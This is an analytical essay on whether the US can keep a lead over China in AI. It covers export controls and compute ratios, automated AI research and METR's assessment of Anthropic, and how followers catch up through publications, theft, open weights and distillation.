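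The controls have worked partly as a tax. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without them. In the example with sixfold yearly growth, a 60% higher price sets a follower back by about three months. The size of the tax depends on which chips the US government allows into China. The think tank IFP estimated that with Nvidia's older Hopper chips, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American ones for 50% more, and that the Chinese state would probably pay part of the difference. Washington has since licensed one of those chips, the H200, for export to China.

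Chinese developers have also obtained restricted chips without a licence, or used them in other countries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House said in July 2026 that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers, along with six other Southeast Asian firms. Such firms matter because a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet.

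BIS targeted such rentals with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is roughly the processing power of 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule is very unlikely to have affected any model yet.

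Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how such policies could change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces controls on smuggling and rentals and withdraws the H200 licences, the 2027 ratio doubles from 6 to 12. By 2030 it is 17 if China struggles to make its own chips, but only 5 if Chinese production goes well. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the 2030 ratio is 3 if Chinese production goes well and 5 if it struggles, the same as under strict controls with successful Chinese production.

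Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that China's leading developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips has just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center.

### One good model or many copies

A country needs a certain amount of compute to train a frontier model, and more for every copy it runs. China can probably train one with a small share of the world's chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer, and judges that it has enough to match leading American training runs of about 100,000 chips. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. All of China's compute together would come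 close to OpenAI's, but pooling it would mean taking chips away from rival companies and their customers.

Running the model with few chips is harder. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, RAND (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but said the American advantage was in the total number and quality of chips, which would matter for transforming the economy. The forecast about models was too early, but the claim about chips has proved more accurate. Kimi K3 is free to download, but it is too large for a desktop computer and needs advanced chips, almost all of which are American.

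In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers what this means if the United States and China have equally good models. With nine times the compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If each country used half of China's total compute for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for running models (8.5 units to China's 0.5, where one unit is China's total compute).

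On this view, controls do little to stop China from reaching a threshold but greatly limit how widely it can use the result. That may change by 2030, when CSIS expects training a single frontier model to take millions of chips if current trends continue. A country with too few chips to run many copies of a model might then also have too few to train one.

### Large advantages and short gaps

Critics of American strategy point out that these resources have not produced a lasting lead in capability. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) thinks export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.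 Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls it a myth that the United States could lock in its advantage.

A percentage gap is a poor measure of this once models score near the top of a test, but the lag in time is also short. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

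A short lag is compatible with a large and useful advantage in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, much less than the national ratio of nine. If compute grows sixfold each year, a ratio of 3.5 gives a lag of about eight months. The growth rate is only illustrative, so the close match with Chhabra's figure is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a particular capability gap may close within a year even if the order of the two countries stays the same for a decade, so a claim that a lead is "durable" should specify which of these it means.

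The trend is harder to explain by a common cause. China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen, so its models should be dropping further behind, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says they are not. Something other than compute must be making up the difference. Chhabra blames distillation (training on the outputs of American models) and says that without it the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months. His company sells the models in question and lobbies for tighter controls, so his estimate is not neutral.

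## Automated AI research and whether it widens a lead

If leads came entirely from compute and money, crossing a capability threshold would do little for a company beyond attracting customers. The ability to do AI research may be an exception because, unlike skill at attacking browsers, it can improve the developer's next model across many tasks. A model that discovers better training methods helps its developer build a successor that is better at hacking, mathematics and office work, and also at discovering training methods.

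Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Automated AI research could bring major strategic surprise, but experts disagree about how likely that is, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop hosted in July 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Some experts see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

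### The feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating, even without more computer chips, if AI systems could do all AI research by themselves.

In this loop, researchers find a better algorithm, which raises software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a given amount of compute can do. The same chips can then run more automated researchers, or better ones. This increases total research effort, so the next improvement comes sooner. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further one takes more effort.

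Whether progress accelerates depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. This number is usually called $r$, and progress accelerates if it is greater than 1.

The reason is that each new doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before, while the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast as they did before the last doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

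$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the previous one. If $r$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If $r$ is 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last, and if $r$ is 0.7, each takes about 35% more.

Acceleration can be slow at first. If the first doubling takes six months and $r$ is 1.2, the second takes 5.3 months and the seventh takes three. The pace therefore takes more than two years to double, which gives a follower plenty of time to react.

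For this reason, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also considers how much faster research becomes at the moment AI takes it over, and how far software is from the physical limits of efficiency. If automation makes research four times as fast at once and $r$ is 1.2, the first six doublings take about seven months, instead of three years at the old pace. Even if $r$ is only 0.7 and the loop dies out, the leader gets through the first five doublings in 15 months instead of 30, though by the sixth its research is slower than it was before automation.

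Eth and Davidson studied how quickly past research effort improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and RAND uses estimates of this kind in its work on economic advantage. The historical evidence for such estimates is weak because compute grew along with the number of researchers, making it hard to tell how much algorithms would have improved without new chips.

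### What a speed-up does to a lead

A faster leader doesn't necessarily have a longer lead. Suppose two companies each double their software efficiency every six months, and the follower is six months behind, so the leader's software is twice as efficient. The leader then automates its research and becomes four times as fast, doubling its efficiency every six weeks. In the table, the follower's starting efficiency is 1.

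| | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag if the follower keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Month 6 | 32 | 2 | 16 | 6 months | 24 months |
| Month 12, follower still at the old pace | 512 | 4 | 128 | 10.5 months | 42 months |
| Month 12, follower also four times as fast since month 6 | 512 | 32 | 16 | 6 months | 6 months |

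After six months, the leader has doubled its efficiency four times and the follower once, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 16. At its old pace, the follower needs four more doublings, or 24 months, to reach the leader's present level. But the backward-looking lag is still six months, because the leader had the follower's present efficiency on the day it sped up. An analyst who tracked only this lag would have seen no change over those six months.

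At month 6 the follower reaches the level at which the leader automated its research. If it speeds up just as much, it stays six months behind and the ratio stays at 16. Automated research has then made the lead in efficiency eight times larger without lengthening the lead in time. If the leader keeps accelerating, the ratio keeps growing even though the follower repeats every step six months later, because the leader improves more in each six months. If diminishing returns slow the leader down, the follower doesn't slow down until six months later, so the ratio shrinks.

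The claim that automated research makes a lead permanent depends on the follower not getting the same speed-up when it reaches the same level of capability. That could happen if the follower has fewer chips or if the leader uses its advantage to stop it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of such a speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR had benchmark scores for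 unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to those models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

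That figure depends a lot on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests this number may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a rather slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

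METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. AI speeding up AI research therefore probably does not explain why Anthropic reached this result first.

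Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on automated AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR criticised the redactions while acknowledging that doing so could lose it access to companies in future, which is some reason to trust it.

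Since METR studied only one company, its estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from the others. If Anthropic alone had sped up in October 2025, it would have gained about six months on everyone else by April 2026. Yet less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on the simulated attack. So either OpenAI had sped up too, or Anthropic had started from behind.

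### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve, includes a capability threshold for automated AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the reason is automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

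On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this decision on how fast it was progressing as a whole and on what it thought its future models would do, and not on the behaviour of the models it already had. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in a technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest model, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

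The wording of a threshold can thus determine when a developer reaches it, as with the number of attempts in AISI's network test. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A rival or government that relied on the public version would have been slightly misled about how fast the company was moving.

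### Whether compute for experiments runs short

Automated AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests require chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, even a thousand brilliant automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, estimates that Anthropic's people would have to work about ten times as fast to double the company's progress. Capability depends on both training compute and software, so if training compute grows as before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not grow faster, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, which is four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research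 uses up the easy ideas sooner.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is research compute.

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

In this formula, progress is only 2.1 times as fast if labour rises fourfold and compute stays the same, but four times as fast if both rise fourfold. Fixed compute therefore slows the feedback loop but never stops it.

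Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as evidence against stricter views of the compute bottleneck. If compute strictly limited progress, Anthropic's extra labour would have made little difference, but its progress roughly doubled. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Much algorithmic progress may also come from methods that only work in larger training runs, in which case a company with a fixed number of chips would run out of things to discover.

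Tadepalli's argument weakens even the first part of this. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic increased that compute in proportion to their output, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's figure of 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not show how fast compute for experiments grew. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a chart of that growth.

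Training a new model from scratch also takes months, but Eth and Davidson think developers could work around both delays. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them each year. Developers can also improve an existing model by training it further, as Moonshot AI did to turn Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A shortage of compute may help the leader if it has more compute than its followers. Parrack estimates that the leading Chinese developer has 3.5 times less compute than the leader. If people do the research and both companies employ the same number, Greenblatt's formula makes the leader's progress $3.5^{0.45}$, or about 1.8, times as fast. Once AI does the research, the amount of labour also depends on chips. The follower can then run 3.5 times fewer AI researchers of the same quality and 3.5 times fewer experiments,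 so the leader progresses 3.5 times as fast. This doesn't account for the follower's easier task, since ideas the leader has already found are easier to find or copy. But it gives a reason why a follower might not get the same speed-up on reaching the same level of capability, and why automated research could turn an advantage in chips into a larger advantage in research.

### Whether returns diminish too fast

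Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so once research speeds up, a company needs more and more labour to keep the new pace. Before AI contributed much, steady hiring and more compute made up for this. Hiring can't grow much faster than it did then, so AI has to supply the rest of the labour, and more of it each year.

So far there is no sign that automated AI research is failing to sustain its own acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) A year is also a short time in which to judge diminishing returns. With an $r$ of 0.7 and an initial fourfold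 speed-up, research would still be faster after 12 months than before automation, and outsiders might well mistake the burst for a runaway loop.

People who accept METR's numbers still disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into stages. The stage where more capability produces more research labour is much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. The stage where more research effort produces more capability, which is where diminishing returns occur, looks only a little stronger. Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating after full automation, but expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast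 even if it doesn't.

Compounding improves a leader's prospects much more than a one-time speed-up does. If the follower gets the same threefold speed-up six months after the leader, the lag remains six months, and the ratio in the example rises from 2 to 8 and stays there. With compounding, the ratio has no obvious ceiling short of the physical limits of software.

### Whether rivals can buy the same tools

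AI companies sell the models that speed up their own research. A rival can subscribe to Claude, have it write code and run experiments, and get some of the speed-up without having caught up to Anthropic.

In the example, the leader gains half a doubling on the follower for every month that only the leader has the automated researcher. If it sells the system after two months and the follower becomes four times as fast too, the ratio stops growing at 4. At the new pace, a fourfold difference is three months of progress, so the follower's lag has fallen from six months to three. If the leader sells the system at once, the ratio stays at 2 and the lag falls to six weeks. Selling research tools can therefore shrink a lead measured in time, even when the follower never learns how the tools work.

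The usual reply is that companies keep their best models to themselves for a while. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and can use perhaps 10,000 times as much compute with them. METR's work supports the claim about stronger models. METR dated models by when most of Anthropic's employees could use them, and some of those models were never released. The compute advantage matters even if a rival buys exactly the same model, because a subscription doesn't include that much compute.

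Anthropic also keeps some of what it has learned secret. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions in METR's report, saying they protect trade secrets that competitors could use to speed up their own research. That suggests rivals can't get the whole speed-up by buying the model.

Holding a model back, though, costs the leader income that would have bought chips, and a competitor with a model almost as good will take the leader's customers. The leader may also decide to slow down for safety. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to do so in September.

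### Whether good coders are good researchers

Most of the evidence for automated research is about programming. Early AI coding tools did not make developers faster in METR's trials, but METR (2026) reported in February that newer tools seemed to. Anthropic says its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. None of this evidence measures whether a model can choose which experiments are worth running.

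Kwa (2026), a note that other METR staff dispute, tries to infer the increase in research output from the increase in code. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and all research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would only double the researcher's output, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is inconsistent with those assumptions. Kwa concludes from several standard economic models that coding tools alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers.

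The conclusion depends on the assumption that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. AI models write long-winded code, and people who can get code with little effort will ask for some that they barely need. A reader of Kwa's note replied that a product team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic's staff believe they have gained much more than a factor of 2. In informal polls on the company's chat system, respondents estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are often bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

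AI could also speed up research without having good judgement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If one idea in 20 works, a team that tests 80 instead of 20 will find four good ones instead of one, but it will need about four times as much compute for its experiments. A company with good researchers and few chips would therefore gain less from such a model than a company with plenty of both.

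METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Jack Clark, another of the company's co-founders, estimates in *Import AI 455* (2026) that there is at least a 60% chance of AI research happening without any human involvement by the end of 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude could be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the methods that work for writing code will also work for choosing the right problems, which nobody outside the companies has been able to test.

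## How followers catch up

Even if AI comes to do most of the research at a leading company, its rivals won't have to repeat all of that research to catch up. They can read the company's papers, hire its staff and train on the answers its models give to customers. How much sooner this lets them catch up depends on which parts of the work they still have to do themselves.

### Knowing that something is possible

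In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier programs, but the company described the design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), it scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. The team had to work out most of the details alone, but it knew that the problem was solvable and roughly what kind of program could solve it. A developer that knows this much can commit staff and chips to a project with much less fear of a dead end.

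The same thing happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. After OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in 2024, several developers built their own within months. One was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though that comparison relies on Epoch AI's guess at the figure for o1. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was probably longer than it looked.

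### Papers and people

A published method can spread in days. When Moonshot AI released the weights (the trained parameters) of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of software for training such models (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). One of these, FlashKDA, speeds up the part of the model that handles long texts. An independent programmer made FlashKDA faster on Nvidia's H100 chips. Within a day, the developers of vLLM, free software for running language models, had tested the improvement on newer chips and adopted it (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026).

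Building a new model with a published method takes much longer. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a leader's new method at once would need perhaps three months for the training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Followers also have to run most of the experiments themselves, even when they can read the leader's papers. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

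Leaders can also use the methods that followers publish. Some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), save more compute in larger training runs, so a follower that publishes such a method may help the leader more than itself.

Followers may learn a leader's unpublished methods by hiring its staff. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, notes that a secret about how to train a model often fits into a few sentences, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets from one employer to the next. A new hire can therefore tell a follower in an afternoon which of a hundred experiments worked, though the follower still lacks the leader's chips, data and software.

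Researchers also move from followers to leaders, who pay better. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The movement of researchers may therefore well favour the United States over China. It probably does more to keep American companies close to one another than to help Chinese companies catch up.

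Buying data from outside suppliers may also help followers catch up. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says Chinese developers seemed to use very little outside data when he visited them in April, but three months later he was hearing about new Chinese data companies and developers who wanted to buy. His co-host Florian Brand thinks the developers may get the same data as their American competitors, only later and perhaps at a discount. Neither knows how much this helps the developers catch up.

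### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the largest single gain. The thief gets all of the model's capabilities without needing the researchers, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, and can train it further. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes stealing it difficult but possible. But the thief needs chips to run the model, and the weights don't reveal the training data or the experiments behind them. To match the leader's next model, the thief has to steal again or do its own research.

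Toner describes thefts of other things. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, who had copied large amounts of confidential material while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, the vast majority of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Followers can probably train on much of that data.

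### Open weights

When a company releases a model's weights, others can get them without stealing them. Anyone who was behind can then match that model about as fast as they can download it and find chips to run it on. They can also train it further, use it to produce training data, or study how it works.

One follower's success can bring many others close to the frontier. Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that many Chinese companies took only six months to roughly match the best open models, and that some began developing such models only after DeepSeek's success. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, so a newcomer that builds on one of the best open models starts only a few months behind.

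A model that is free to download can still need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte file. Much of the model consists of 896 parts called experts, only 16 of which work on any given token. This saves a lot of computation, but the chips have to hold all the experts in memory because the next token may need different ones. The file alone would fill the memory of about 20 H100 chips. vLLM's developers could barely fit the model onto a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and needed at least 16 of the older B200s. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more chips, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

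Adapting a model of this size is harder still. Brand expected outsiders to need a lot of engineering before they could train Kimi K3 further, and Lambert guessed that this work could add a month to the time before people could use it at scale. Most people will instead pay a company to run it. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million tokens, which the Council on Foreign Relations notes is more than some versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models cost.

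American companies also build on Chinese open models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, based its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the Kimi model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute, and Cursor's further training for the rest.

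### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small model (the student) to match the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next word. If the teacher gave Canberra 90% and Sydney 8% as the next word after "The capital of Australia is", the student would learn to match both numbers. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually send customers only the finished text, so a rival can't do this.

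Today, distillation usually means training one model on another's answers. The follower sends the teacher model a large number of prompts, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest, word by word. The follower can also have the teacher grade its model's answers or write new exercises for it. Developers often do the same with their own models. For example, Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

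Distillation saves trial and error when developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model can't learn this way from a problem it never solves. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If training on a teacher's worked solutions raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%, and the model can then improve through reinforcement learning.

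Worked solutions can also come from people. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that American developers pay companies like Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. He thinks Chinese developers could hire Chinese experts to do the same, but that a model's answers are much cheaper and nearly as good.

DeepSeek distilled R1 by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples from it. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distilled models tend to do better on well-known benchmarks than on other tasks, so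 the true saving may be smaller than it looks.

### What distillation leaves out

A developer that distills other models still has much of the training left to do. The American company Thinking Machines openly used data from other developers' open models, including Kimi K2.5, to train its model Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). But distillation helped with a fairly short stage between two expensive ones. Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* reports that the company first trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then used the teacher models' answers, and after that spent most of the remaining compute on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at various tasks.

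In reinforcement learning, the teacher's attempts are a poor substitute for the student's own, because the method makes a model more likely to repeat its own successes and less likely to repeat its own mistakes. Producing the student's attempts takes most of the compute, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The follower also has to build thousands of tasks that are hard enough to be useful, and answer-checking programs that the model can't fool.

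### The scale Anthropic alleges

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated June 10, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of doing the same through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

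In October, the American think tank SCSP combined the two disclosures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude and about 49,000 accounts. These are Anthropic's allegations, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
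|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |

The rows add up to slightly more than the total because Anthropic rounded its February figures down to 16 million.

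Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share negligible and estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot AI together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That is a lot for this kind of data, since RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* lists a prominent public dataset from 2025 with about 10 billion. Even 400 billion tokens is less than 1% of the number in Inkling's first stage of training, though a token of worked reasoning is worth much more than a token of ordinary web text.

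Followers can also switch quickly to a new teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A follower can therefore start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, but training on them takes longer.

### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

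Anthropic says the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models through distillation. Its head of national security policy thinks the American lead would be about twice as long without distillation. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says it lets companies skip a significant percentage of an enormously expensive training process at almost no cost, but that they still need chips to do the rest.

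Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow so closely. Beren expects that losing access to American models would not slow them much. He points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions. The method was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly, but it worked. Lambert believes that distillation mattered more a few years ago, when copying a teacher model's answers could take a model most of the way to the frontier, and that it now gains a follower a few months in a particular field.

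Beren and Lambert are not neutral either. Beren's company, Zyphra, trains on output from other companies' models, and Lambert has worked on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers also used such data.

Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, and its style resembles that of Claude Fable. McGuire takes this as a sign of distillation. Brand agrees that models pick up such habits from a teacher model's answers, but says this happens in a comparatively cheap stage of training, before the stage that produces the strongest abilities. Claude's answers that people have posted online could also have contributed. These habits are therefore fairly good evidence that Kimi K3 learned from Claude in some way, but weak evidence of how much it learned.

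The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that distillation is becoming more important because a follower can use a strong model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert replies that a large run has tens of millions of attempts, and that grading them all with the best American models would be very slow and extremely expensive. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, so developers do try this, but DeepSeek's 150,000 total exchanges with Claude could have graded only a small fraction of such a run.

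Moonshot AI's recent progress in hacking also suggests that distillation only partly explains how followers catch up. Claude's answers probably contain little advanced hacking, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro did as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Moonshot AI probably achieved this mostly with its own training, although planning and programming skills learned from Claude may have helped.

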